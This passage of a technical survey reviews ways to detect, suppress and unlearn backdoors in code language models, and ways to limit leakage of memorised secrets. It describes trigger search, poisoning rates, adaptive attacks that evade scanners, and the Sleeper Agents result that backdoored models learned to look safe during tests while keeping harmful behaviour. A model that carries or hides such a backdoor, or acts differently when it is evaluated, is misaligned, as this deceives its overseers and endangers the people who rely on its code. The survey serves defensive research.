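3. Add one token from a vocabulary to all 20 prompts and gather the model's outputs. Repeat this for each token in the vocabulary.
4. Convert each line of output into a syntax tree, a representation of its grammatical structure, and replace names and values with placeholders. Lines that differ only in a file name now match. Group the outputs line by line for as long as one or two structures stand out.
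5. Rebuild the most common version of each recurring structure and ask a language model, GPT-5-mini, whether it contains the chosen flaw. If it does, report the model as poisoned.

In step 4, a structure clearly dominates if its group has more than five outputs and at least twice as many as the next largest. If 20 outputs form groups of 12, 5 and 3, the group of 12 qualifies. Groups of 7, 6, 4 and 3 have no clear winner, so CodeScan measures how evenly the outputs are spread, using the entropy

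H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of outputs in group i. The maximum for four groups is log₂ 4 = 2. Here H is 1.93, or 96% of the maximum. That is above the 85% cutoff, so CodeScan stops following these outputs. The list of months would pass this step easily, but the judge in step 5 should reject it as harmless.

#### How well it worked

The team scanned 117 models. Of these, 84 poisoned and 27 clean models had about 7 billion parameters, and the other six were larger poisoned models with up to 34 billion. All the tests used Python code. Some of the poisoned models had backdoors, and others had been poisoned without a trigger. CodeScan can also detect the second kind because it doesn't search for a trigger.

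CodeScan's average F1 score on the 84 smaller poisoned models was about 0.98. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

It reaches 1 only if both are perfect. The team counted an alarm as correct only if CodeScan also recovered the right kind of insecure code. The reported figures correspond to alarms on all 84 models, with the right kind of insecure code recovered from 81. CodeScan also detected poisoning in all six larger models.

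The F1 score leaves out the clean models. CodeScan wrongly flagged two of the 27, a false positive rate of 7.41%. With so few models, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 24%. If 1% of the models on a download site were poisoned, a false positive rate of 7.41% would mean that nearly nine in ten alarms were false. Scanning for several classes of flaw also increases the chance of a false alarm, because each scan could wrongly flag a clean model.

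Clean models also write insecure code, which makes this problem worse. Their code often accepted connections from every network, because code in tutorials does the same. Yan and colleagues told the judge to ignore the most common form of this flaw. Anyone else using the scan would have to find such habits for every new class of flaw, or accept more false alarms. But some buyers may not care whether a model learned to write insecure code from an attacker or from a tutorial.

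Much of CodeScan's accuracy comes from the judge. In a test without the syntax tree comparison, the judge examined every batch of outputs, identified the right flaw in 77 of the 84 models and wrongly flagged three clean ones. Comparing syntax trees first improved those results slightly and made the scan three times as fast.

The average scan took 58 minutes, compared with four and a half hours for BAIT. Both averages come from poisoned models, where a scan can stop as soon as it finds something. A scan of a clean model has no such stopping point, and the team limited every scan to six hours. Each class of flaw needs its own scan, so checking one model that contained three planted flaws took about nine hours.

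#### Attackers who know about CodeScan

Yan and colleagues also tested whether an attack with less poison could still work but escape detection. They used one model and one class of flaw, and gave CodeScan the first token of the target. No amount of poison they tried made the attack both reliable and undetected. In another test, they planted three differently written versions of the same flaw in one model. CodeScan found two and missed the third, which the model rarely produced even with the trigger.

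The judge is a more serious weakness. GPT-4 detected only 12% of insecure programs disguised to fool it, while GPT-5-mini detected about 95% of the same programs. But when the team used GPT-5 to disguise the code, they no longer had a judge strong enough to check the results, so they inspected the outputs themselves. They also supplied the target's first token. CodeScan recovered the insecure pattern with this help, but the test does not establish that it could have found the poisoning unaided.

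### Microsoft's search for triggers

CodeScan works only if the buyer can name the flaw in advance. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from what the model has memorised. The scanner needs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. Microsoft says it uses three signals.

- **Unusual internal activity.** Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the processing of later ones. In poisoned models, the trigger's tokens were closely linked to one another but only weakly to the rest of the prompt. The trigger also made the output more predictable.
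- **Leaked training examples.** Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. When the team let the models generate text with almost no prompt, the results often included those examples, with the trigger in them.
- **Inexact triggers.** Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner does not have to recover all of it.

The scanner first collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings and finds fragments that recur in them. It then puts each fragment x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

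L(x) = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence,

averaged over the prompts. The first term measures how strongly the rest of the prompt is linked to the fragment, the second how unpredictable the output is, and the third how likely the model's normal answer remains. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each. A real trigger should have a low total. The scanner takes the ten fragments with the lowest totals and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

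Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed hostile phrase. The scanner detected 36 of these 41 (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. The lack of false positives is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 20%.

The other six models wrote insecure code when the trigger was present. The scanner detected five of them, but a test of six models built from only two base models is weak evidence. This kind of backdoor is harder to find than one that outputs a fixed phrase, because there are many ways to write insecure code and the output is less predictable. Microsoft lists this as a known limitation.

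For these six models, a detection meant that some fragment at least doubled the share of programs in which the static analysis tool CodeQL found security flaws. In one of the five detections, the fragment was code that looked nothing like the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an inexact trigger, but it might also lead a clean model to write insecure code, so this detection is less convincing than the others.

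The test conditions also favoured the scanner. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, compared with 1% to 5% in the CodeScan tests. A backdoor made from a few hundred documents in a huge pretraining collection might leak much less. The prompts in the insecure-code test came from the same collection as the poisoned examples, and a real buyer wouldn't have that collection. The search doesn't require knowledge of the attacker's aim, but the last step requires some way to measure harmful behaviour, such as CodeQL.

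### Choosing a scanner and reading a clean result

| | BAIT | CodeScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries that return token probabilities | Queries that return text | The model's files |
| Needed in advance | 20 ordinary prompts | A class of flaw, 20 prompts for it and a judge | Ordinary prompts and a measure of harmful behaviour |
| Main work | Trying every token as a first word | Trying every token, separately for each class | Collecting 510 outputs and testing recurring fragments |
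| Poisoning without a trigger | Possible in principle, but unreliable for code | Yes | No |

Someone who rents a model can't use Microsoft's scanner and may not get the token probabilities that BAIT needs. CodeScan needs only the model's text outputs, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 prompts, one complete pass takes 640,000 of them for each class of flaw. A hosted service might charge heavily for that many requests or block them.

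Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their own models with the fixed phrase. Its detection rate ranged from 43% to 92% in the three model families where it finished within 24 hours, compared with 67% to 100% for their scanner. Nobody has yet compared CodeScan and Microsoft's scanner on the same models, and the two test for different things. A clean result from CodeScan means it did not find a particular class of flaw in a particular kind of program. A backdoor that makes a coding agent run a harmful command, like the one Hu and colleagues planted, might not belong to any class on the buyer's list.

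A clean result from Microsoft's scanner is weak evidence that a model has no triggers that depend on meaning instead of fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series. The researchers generated 512 texts from the model without a prompt to see whether the trigger would leak. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The researchers tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, not the complete program, but the scanner can only test fragments that appear in the model's output.

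Finding such a trigger is difficult even for someone who knows what the backdoor does. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the harmful action to its trigger using the model's internal activity. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Defenders can also watch for the backdoor while the model is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier experiments that used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect when a backdoor was about to act. The probes achieved an area under the curve above 0.99, in some cases without any examples of the trigger. The paper warns that this signal may be absent in other model families or in a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

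## Suppressing or erasing a backdoor

A developer who suspects a backdoor doesn't always have to discard the model. Researchers have tried to intervene during training on data that may be poisoned, after training by erasing the backdoor, when an input arrives, and while the model generates its answer. The choice depends on access to the model, since only the company that trains it can change how it learns, and a company that rents it can at most clean the inputs or compare outputs.

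### Limiting what surprising examples can teach

Models tend to learn the main patterns in their data first and rarer ones later. In *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that models also learn backdoors after the main patterns. In one experiment, the attack success rate jumped to nearly 90% by the third pass through the training data.

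They trace the problem to cross-entropy, the measure of error, or loss, that training usually reduces. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, the loss for that token is −log p, and the strength of the correction grows as 1/p. The strength is 2 at a probability of 0.5 and 1,000 at 0.001. A normal model gives very low probabilities to the outputs in poisoned examples, so these examples can have an enormous influence on training.

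Yang and colleagues' replacement, called DeCE, limits that influence. For an output of T tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ y′ₜᵢ log p′ₜᵢ,

where i runs over the vocabulary. This is ordinary cross-entropy with altered versions of the correct answer y and the model's prediction p:

y′ = (1 − ε)y + ε/V

p′ = αⁿp + (1 − αⁿ)y′

Here V is the vocabulary size, n is the current epoch number, α is slightly below 1 and ε is usually 0.05 or 0.1.

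The formula for p′ mixes some of the correct answer into the model's prediction. In early epochs αⁿ is close to 1, so the loss is close to the ordinary loss. Later, even a correct token to which the model assigns zero probability counts as partly predicted, which weakens the correction. Leaving ε aside, the strength of the correction can't exceed αⁿ/(1 − αⁿ). With α = 0.99, this limit is 99 in the first epoch, about 9.5 in the tenth and 4.5 in the twentieth.

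The formula for y′ gives every token in the vocabulary a tiny share of the target probability, which stops the corrections from shrinking to nothing as the mixing increases. When the team set ε to zero, the quality score of the generated code fell to zero.

The main tests used five models with 125 to 350 million parameters. The models wrote Python and Java code containing database queries, or repaired Java code. The team poisoned 5% of the training examples for writing code and 1% of those for repair. DeCE cut the attack success rate to 0.05% or less in all 45 combinations of model, task and trigger, including many where it had been above 95%.

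The loss of ordinary performance was usually small. In one test of CodeT5 on Python, however, BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 74.7 to 71.7. A variant that also compares code structure fell from 80.0 to 73.6.

DeCE also worked on models with about 7 billion parameters. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems with tests, it cut the attack success rate against CodeLlama-7B from 63.41% to 1.22%. With DeCE, the model solved 31.71% of the problems, compared with 26.83% after poisoning without DeCE and 32.93% after training on clean data.

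Yang and colleagues discuss an adaptive attack against DeCE but did not run one. They expect an attacker to poison more of the data, so that the model learns the trigger before DeCE's limit tightens. None of their tests poisoned more than 10% of the data. Pretraining is another gap, because the limit tightens from one epoch to the next and pretraining often goes through most of the data only once.

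### Cleaning the input

A company that receives a finished model can try to remove triggers from the code it submits. *CodePurify* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this by hiding parts of the input and measuring how the model's confidence in its original answer changes. The answer depends almost entirely on the trigger if there is one, whereas many parts of clean code affect it.

1. Hide each name and each statement in turn, and record the change in confidence, Iᵢ.
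2. Convert the changes to shares, Pᵢ = exp(Iᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(Iⱼ), and compute their entropy, H = −Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ. A low entropy means that one part dominates.
3. If H is below a cutoff, let CodeBERT replace the part with the largest change. Otherwise, leave the code alone.

Suppose a snippet has five parts. If hiding the trigger changes the confidence by 0.68 and hiding any other part changes nothing, H is 1.56. If all five parts matter equally, H is 1.61. The difference is small, and the maximum H rises with the number of parts, so the cutoff needs careful tuning on clean code. For users without clean code, Mu and colleagues recommend a cutoff of 0.1. Their published formula can't produce a value below about 0.58 for a snippet with two or more parts, so that cutoff must be on a different scale.

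The tests of CodePurify covered two models, three tasks, four attacks and two poisoning rates. The table gives averages without and with CodePurify. Ordinary performance is measured by accuracy for the two detection tasks and by BLEU for repair.

| Task and model | Attack success rate | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|
| Finding defects, CodeBERT | 99.92% → 44.24% | 62.52% → 62.29% |
| Finding defects, CodeT5 | 99.10% → 4.32% | 60.54% → 59.56% |
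| Finding duplicated code, CodeBERT | 100% → 17.98% | 96.93% → 96.62% |
| Finding duplicated code, CodeT5 | 100% → 16.86% | 97.31% → 95.82% |
| Repair, CodeBERT | 99.53% → 2.39% | 83.29 → 83.14 |
| Repair, CodeT5 | 98.97% → 2.56% | 83.59 → 83.45 |

CodePurify was least effective for CodeBERT on defect detection. However, ordinary mistakes may account for much of the remaining 44.24%, as they did for CodeBERT in the KillBadCode tests.

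The entropy check matters mainly for clean inputs. Skipping it and altering every input stopped slightly more attacks, but average BLEU on repair fell by 25% for CodeBERT and 32% for CodeT5. With the check, scanning a function for defects took 0.21 seconds instead of 0.01. None of the attacks was adapted to CodePurify, so the results don't show how it would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

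### Comparing two versions of a request

*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Flaws in a chip's circuits can't be patched after manufacture the way software flaws can, so stopping the model from writing them is especially valuable.

The method assumes that attackers hide triggers in words that don't affect what the chip must do. In the request "Design an elegant 8-bit counter", "elegant" would make a better trigger than "8-bit", because tests would expose a design with the wrong number of bits. A small extra model first reduces the request to its functional requirements, here "8-bit counter". The code model then scores every possible next token twice, once for the full request and once for the reduced one, and combines the scores:

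score = reduced + exp(−βD) × (full − reduced).

D is the root mean square difference between the two sets of scores, and β, normally 1.5, sets how quickly the difference loses weight as D grows. When D is 0.1, the difference keeps 86% of its weight, so the model mostly follows the full request. When D is 2, the difference keeps only 5%.

The team fine-tuned three models with about 7 billion parameters on roughly 12,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned, and tested three kinds of trigger. On VerilogEval-v2, a benchmark of 156 tasks, the defence cut the average attack success rate from 89% to 2.16%. Paraphrasing each request with GPT-5 left it at 23.93%. On ResBench, which has 56 problems, the main results give an average of 1.39% with the defence, but the figures in another table for the same setting average about 2.6%.

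The defended models solved about as many VerilogEval tasks as models trained on clean data. DeepSeek-Coder solved 42.52% with the defence and 42.31% with clean training, while Qwen2.5-Coder solved 44.66% and 41.67%. CodeLlama's reported improvement, from 35.26% with clean training to 44.16% with the defence, is doubtful because some of its defended percentages are impossible with 156 tasks. They fit 132 tasks for one attack and 84 for the other two. If tasks are missing, CodeLlama's attack success rate of 3.07% is also uncertain. All the defended scores come from requests containing triggers, so they don't directly measure how much the defence worsens results for ordinary users.

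Yang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how far a trigger can push the scores. If D equals the size of the push Δ, the push that remains is Δ × exp(−βΔ). This is largest at Δ = 1/β, where it equals 1/(βe), or about 0.25 for β = 1.5. But D averages over the whole vocabulary, so if the trigger raises the score of only one token out of 32,000, the limit rises to about 44, far more than the usual gap between competing tokens. The evidence for the method therefore comes from its test results rather than this proof.

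A trigger disguised as a functional requirement could survive the reduction, a possibility the team acknowledges but did not test. They did try ignoring the written request and using only the chip's name and its list of inputs and outputs. At β = 1.5, this stopped every attack on Qwen2.5-Coder, but the share of tasks solved fell from 45.94% to 17.10%.

The method also needs two calculations for every token and the model's scores for its whole vocabulary, which a rented service may not provide. For other programming languages, someone would have to train a new model to reduce the requests.

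### Finding the trigger and unlearning it

Defences that clean inputs or compare outputs leave the backdoor in the model. Unlearning tries to remove it with further training. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents EliBadCode, an unlearning method that first has to find the trigger.

For each answer y that the model can give, EliBadCode searches for a trigger t that minimises the average loss

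L(f(s + t), y)

over a small set of clean snippets s, where f is the model. For a defect detector, this means looking for a name that turns "defective" into "not defective", and for one that does the opposite. If one direction is much easier, it probably leads to the attacker's chosen answer.

CodeBERT's vocabulary has 50,265 tokens, so there are about 127 trillion possible three-token triggers. EliBadCode searches only tokens that could form a valid name in the programming language. It inserts them where changing a name normally makes little difference, and chooses what to try next using the model's gradients, which estimate how each substitution would affect the loss. It then drops any tokens that contribute nothing.

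The standard unlearning step fine-tunes the model to minimise

(loss on clean examples) − (loss on triggered examples labelled with the attacker's answer).

The first term preserves ordinary performance. The second has a minus sign, so it rewards the model for no longer giving the attacker's answer when the input contains the trigger.

Sun and colleagues tested three attacks on CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, another small code model, across three tasks: detecting defects, finding duplicated code and searching for code. One attack's average success rate on defect detection fell from 99.76% to 2.64%, while accuracy fell by only 0.01%. They also report removing a backdoor from the larger StarCoder.

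EliBadCode needs the model's files, and it assumes that most answers are unaffected and that the attacker planted only one backdoor. It searches only for triggers made of names. A defect detector has just two answers to try, but a model that writes code has countless possible outputs, so a defender would need some idea of the harmful output before starting the search, as with CodeScan.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

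A model can also learn trigger-like behaviour from clean data. If the functions containing a variable called "teapot" all happened to be free of defects, a detector might learn to treat that name as a sign of good code. Chen, Sun and colleagues studied these "natural backdoors" in *Securing Code Understanding* (June 2026). They ran EliBadCode's search on normally trained models and found triggers in all of them. On defect detection, the triggers changed 68.1% of the relevant answers from UniXcoder, 37.7% from CodeBERT and 6.4% from CodeT5. The rates were usually below 10% for summarising and repairing code.

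Biased training data seems to be one cause of these triggers. Every trigger the team analysed in code search and summarisation contained at least one word with an unusually strong link to the target answer in the training data. Removing that word weakened the trigger much more than removing other words. Changing training settings such as the learning rate made little difference.

The linked words did little on their own, however. Many of the complete triggers were odd compound names that programmers are unlikely to type by accident, so the greater danger is probably an attacker who searches for them. But in code search, one common variable name was enough to move an insecure snippet from sixth place to second.

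Chen and colleagues then tested five defences against these triggers. The table shows the attack success rates for defect detection.

| Defence | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% |
| Activation clustering | 23.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| KillBadCode | 43.6% | 4.3% | 62.5% |
| DeCE | 47.1% | 11.6% | 68.4% |
| CodePurify | 15.4% | 4.6% | 29.1% |
| Unlearning | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% |

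Unlearning worked best by far for CodeBERT and UniXcoder. For CodeT5, KillBadCode and CodePurify did slightly better than unlearning, although there was little left to remove. DeCE, which had almost eliminated planted backdoors in its own tests, made the problem worse for CodeBERT and CodeT5.

Methods designed for planted triggers look for something abnormal. KillBadCode discards training examples that contain unnatural-looking tokens, but natural triggers are made of words that normally appear in the data. Activation clustering works only if triggered examples form a separate group inside the model. In CodeBERT's last layer, planted triggers shifted the internal vectors by an average of 7.82 and natural ones by only 2.82, which is too little to separate them. DeCE limits the influence of examples whose labels conflict with the model's predictions. The examples behind a natural backdoor have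 correct labels, so they probably don't cause such a conflict.

Unlearning doesn't depend on where a trigger came from, but it can only work on triggers that someone has found. Chen and colleagues built a second search program, ScanNBT, which starts again after each discovery and avoids the tokens it has already used. In one defect detection test, the share of distinct tokens among the triggers was 0.93 with ScanNBT and 0.21 with EliBadCode's search, which took about the same time. EliBadCode had evidently missed many triggers, and the team warns that an attacker who finds one of them could succeed almost as often as before unlearning.

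The comparison is biased towards unlearning because the test triggers came from the same kind of search that supplies its training examples. The 1.9% measures how well unlearning removed known triggers, and others may remain. The result for the retrained models could also be too low, since a fresh search might find triggers that work better on each one. Unlearning also lowered UniXcoder's code search score, which measures how highly it ranks the right result, from 82.6 to 78.0.

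### Safety training as a remedy

The safety training that most chat models already receive can fail to remove a backdoor, so defenders may still need to find the trigger. In their 2024 "Sleeper Agents" study, summarised in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models. They then applied fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Backdoors could survive all three. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they appeared safe in tests but kept the harmful behaviour.

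A likely reason is that training corrects only behaviour that the model shows during training. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the model never gives the harmful response, so training doesn't correct it. Unlearning avoids this problem by putting the recovered trigger into the training examples.

Later results are mixed. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived when the model was trained on clean data to act as a coding agent, although that training was not designed for safety. In the study of sequential data poisoning, preference training switched off the backdoor, but the researchers could confirm this only because they knew the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether safety training has removed the backdoor or left it dormant.

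## Keeping private training data from leaking

Code models can memorise the passwords, access keys and personal details that programmers leave in public code. Rabin, McGregor and Judd (2025), in *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation*, cite a scan of about 1.5 million GitHub files, uploaded over 75 days, that found more than 142,000 passwords. A model that has memorised one of them may reveal it to an attacker who tries to extract it, or to a programmer who asks for help with something unrelated, such as a unit conversion.

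### What code models memorise

In *Scrub It Out!*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned a public collection of 5.3 million Python samples for training code models. About 18% contained something sensitive, such as an email address, an IP address or a key. They tested two small models on roughly half a million of these samples each and report that both had memorised sensitive data from about 7% of the whole collection.

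That figure probably overstates the danger. The team gave each model the text before and within a secret and counted how many of the secret's tokens it predicted correctly. They counted a secret as memorised if this score was above the model's average on code it had never seen. Some unseen code also scores above that average, and email addresses have predictable endings, so a model can pass this test without having memorised the secret. The unseen code was in programming languages missing from the models' training data, which probably made the cutoff even easier to pass.

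Much of what models memorise is harmless. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (Catal, Rani and Gall, 2025) found that code models memorised licence notices far more often than any other kind of text, probably because the same few notices appear in so many files. But the models also reproduced control flow statements, usually with small changes. These statements determine what a program does in each case, and in a company's private code they can contain its business rules.

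A model can leak a business rule without copying the text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna et al., 2026) compared four open models trained on a set of functions with earlier versions that hadn't yet trained on them. Both versions completed each function, and a coding agent ran the results and the original on about ten inputs. The researchers counted the logic as memorised if the later model's function behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs, the earlier model's did not, and the later model's text was clearly different from the original. This happened for 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions, depending on the model and programming language. In one case, the model completely restructured the code but reproduced values for particular cities that were hard-coded in the original.

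The later models may also be better at programming in general, so some of these matches could come from skill rather than memorization. Meeus and colleagues selected functions with meaningful logic, so the percentages don't apply to code as a whole.

### Why repetition matters

The best-known evidence on repetition comes from models of ordinary web text. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) measured how often models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters reproduced sequences from their training data. A sequence that occurred 10 times in the data was reproduced about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. If the relationship is a power law, the rate grows with the cube of the number of copies, so doubling the copies would make a leak eight times as likely. The models very rarely reproduced sequences that occurred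 only once.

Kandpal and colleagues left open whether code would show the same pattern. Later studies support a link between repetition and memorisation in code, although they don't confirm the exact ratio. Catal and colleagues found that fine-tuned code models were more likely to memorise frequent snippets. Meeus and colleagues (2026) found that Python functions the largest model reproduced almost word for word had an average of 4.8 near copies in the training data, compared with 0.2 for functions it didn't reproduce. Repetition is a particular problem for secrets because programmers copy whole projects, and each copy can contain the same password.

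A finding first announced in 2025 suggests that models can memorise even random-looking keys. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Secret Leakage Risks in Code LLMs*, examined 240,000 sequences from the training data of OLMo-1B, a small open model. The model reproduced 847 of them perfectly, including 102 random-looking strings that the team identified as secrets.

They attribute this to the way models divide text into tokens. A common word is usually a single token, while a random key breaks up into many short ones, most of them one to three characters long. These short tokens recur often, which makes the key less varied when counted in tokens. The team found that secrets had higher entropy, a measure of variety, than other text when counted in characters (6.1 bits against 4.7) but lower entropy when counted in tokens (8.1 against 11.2). They call this "gibberish bias".

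The comparison of tokens is unfair, however, because the 102 secrets contained only 1,047 different tokens, which limited their entropy to log₂ 1,047, or about 10 bits. The much larger sample of other text had no such limit. The study also doesn't report how many secrets the model failed to reproduce, so it can't establish that keys are easier to memorise than other text. But the model did reproduce 102 secrets, which shows that a key can leak even if it looks random.

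Chen and colleagues suggested splitting secrets into single characters but did not test this. Developers would have to find the secrets first, and could then delete them instead.

### Removing secrets and copies before training

A secret scanner searches for strings that follow a known format. Many online services issue keys with a fixed prefix and length, which makes them easy to recognise. When the scanner finds a key, the developer can discard the file, or replace the key with a placeholder so that the model can still learn from the rest of the code.

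Passwords are harder to find because people can choose almost anything. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the scanner they used, detect-secrets, recognises only a limited set of patterns. Rabin and colleagues checked a random sample of their own scanner's matches by hand but did not publish an error rate. Neither team measured recall, which would require files in which someone had already found every secret.

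The effect on the finished model is easier to measure. Rabin and colleagues compared OLMo-7B with its successor, OLMo-7B-v1.7. The developers had trained them on different releases of the same dataset, and the code in the second release had been filtered to remove email addresses and keys. The second release had slightly more code files than the first, but 91% fewer files with an email address and 65% fewer with a key. Files with phone numbers rose by 16%, apparently because the filter didn't cover them.

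The researchers then gave both models ordinary programming and mathematics tasks, with ten attempts at each. The share of tasks on which a model revealed sensitive training data fell from 0.54% to 0.1%, and neither model revealed a key. They also simulated an attacker who already knew part of the training data. The attacker's success rate over ten attempts rose by 29%, to 2.41%.

Filtering may not have caused either change. The releases also differed in where their code came from and how thoroughly the developers had removed duplicates, and each result rests on at most a few dozen leaks. The simulated attacks targeted only secrets that were still in each model's training data, so they don't measure how many secrets had become safe. If 65% fewer files contain a key and each remaining key is 29% more likely to leak, the expected number of leaked keys still falls by about 55%.

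The evidence for removing duplicates is stronger. Kandpal and colleagues compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on the original dataset and the other on a version without repeated passages. They generated a million texts with each. The first model reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training data, and the second reproduced 68,090, about 21 times fewer. They cite earlier work in which removing duplicates did not make the model worse at predicting text.

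This experiment removed only exact duplicates at least 50 tokens long. A GitHub access token has 40 characters, and so at most 40 model tokens. If one appeared in ten otherwise different files, this method would keep all ten copies, and so would comparing whole files. Developers who want to protect keys therefore also need a scanner, which they could use to count how often each key occurs.

Removing copied text may also do little to protect business logic. Meeus and colleagues' largest model reproduced the logic of some functions in different words. On average, these functions had only 0.9 textual copies in the Python training data but 83 functions with similar meaning, compared with 14 for functions the model didn't reproduce. The team recommends removing functions with similar meaning too, but hasn't tested how much this would help or how much useful variety the model would lose.

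### Limiting what one record can teach

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one training record can change the trained model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

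Differential privacy limits how much including a particular key in the training data can raise the probability of producing a model that reveals it. Epsilon (ε) sets the maximum factor, which is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1 and 22,000 for ε = 10. Delta (δ) is an additional probability added to the resulting limit.

Suppose a model trained without the key would reveal it by coincidence one time in a million. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, training on the key could raise this to at most about 103 times in a million. Nearly all the increase comes from δ, so a small ε gives little protection unless δ is also tiny.

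The usual way to train a language model under this limit changes each training step.

1. Draw a random batch, giving every record the same independent chance of inclusion.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each record. This is the direction and size of the change to the model's parameters that would improve its predictions for that record.
3. Clip the gradients by multiplying each one by min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is its length and C is the maximum length allowed. If C is 1.5, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, shrinks to (0.9, 1.2).
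4. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise. For a given level of privacy, a larger C requires more noise.
5. Update the model and add the privacy cost of this step to a running total.

Clipping limits how much an unusual record, such as a file with a random key, can affect the model. Added noise then makes it hard to tell whether the record was in the training data.

#### The test on code models

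Catal and colleagues describe their December 2025 paper as the first comprehensive study of differential privacy in code models. They fine-tuned six models: CodeLlama-Python with 7 and 13 billion parameters, CodeGen-Mono with 2 and 6 billion, and DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 and 6.7 billion. They collected 1,346 files from 25 popular Python projects that were newer than any of the models, and set aside a fifth for testing. They trained each model once without differential privacy and once at each of three privacy levels (ε = 0.1, 1 and 10), giving 24 models.

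The team then tested whether each model could reproduce 3,000 snippets from the training files, either exactly or with small changes. They excluded anything the model had memorised before fine-tuning. Even the weakest setting, ε = 10, reduced memorisation of licence notices by about 70% and of import statements, which load other packages, by almost 100%. It reduced memorisation of control flow statements, the kind of code most likely to contain business rules, by only about 20%. The study doesn't give separate results for keys or passwords.

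At ε = 0.1 and ε = 1, the drop in overall memorisation had a p-value of 0.031, the lowest this test can give for six models, which means that all six memorised less. The differences between the three privacy levels were not statistically significant. This is surprising because the formal guarantee at ε = 10 is extremely weak. Clipping and a little noise evidently stopped these models from memorising much of the data, but the guarantee is too weak to ensure that they would stop a stronger attack.

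Catal and colleagues weaken the guarantee further by setting δ to one divided by the number of training samples. A procedure that picked one sample at random and published it in full would satisfy that limit. Judging by the size of the dataset, they probably had a few thousand samples, which would make δ larger than the 0.0001 in the example above.

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, private fine-tuning had no statistically significant effect on the models' ability to write working code. The team tested this with the Python problems in HumanEval and 45 more based on the training files. Training time and energy use rose, but not significantly. The models became slightly worse at predicting unseen code from the same projects, and this decline was statistically significant at ε = 0.1 and ε = 1.

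This doesn't prove that differential privacy leaves coding ability intact. With six models, the test could hardly detect a loss unless every model got worse. The models had also learned to program before the experiment, and fine-tuning on a small dataset with noise had little chance to damage that ability. Pretraining a code model with differential privacy would be a much harder test. Chu and colleagues warn, citing earlier work, that differential privacy makes it hard for models to learn rare patterns, which could include little-used programming languages. Private fine-tuning also doesn't protect secrets that the model memorised in pretraining.

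#### One secret in many records

The guarantee covers one record at a time, but a secret can appear in several. If the same key is in k records, removing it changes all k, and the limit grows from ε to kε. With ε = 1 and ten copies, the factor rises from e^ε ≈ 2.7 to e^(10ε), or about 22,000, and δ also increases. Kandpal and colleagues therefore consider removing duplicates necessary even when training with differential privacy.

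In Catal and colleagues' study, a record was a piece of a file with up to 1,024 tokens, and neighbouring pieces overlapped, so a key that occurred only once could be in more than one record. A developer could instead treat all the code from one customer as a single record, which would protect a key that the customer had copied into every file. That would require more noise for the same ε, or many more customers, and still wouldn't protect a key that several customers shared.

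### Erasing secrets from a finished model

A developer may discover a leak only after releasing a model, or may receive a request to delete someone's personal data under privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR. Chu and colleagues designed CodeEraser for these cases. Earlier unlearning methods made the model forget a whole code sample, including the harmless programming around the secret. CodeEraser first uses a scanner to separate the secret s from the surrounding code c, then trains the model to minimise

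−L(s) + γL(c) + λK.

L is the ordinary training loss. The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting the secret, and the second term preserves its ability to write the surrounding code. K compares the model's predictions with those it made before unlearning. It rewards the model for moving away from its old predictions on the secret and for keeping them on a separate set of harmless code. The weights γ and λ were 0.5 and 0.1 in the tests.

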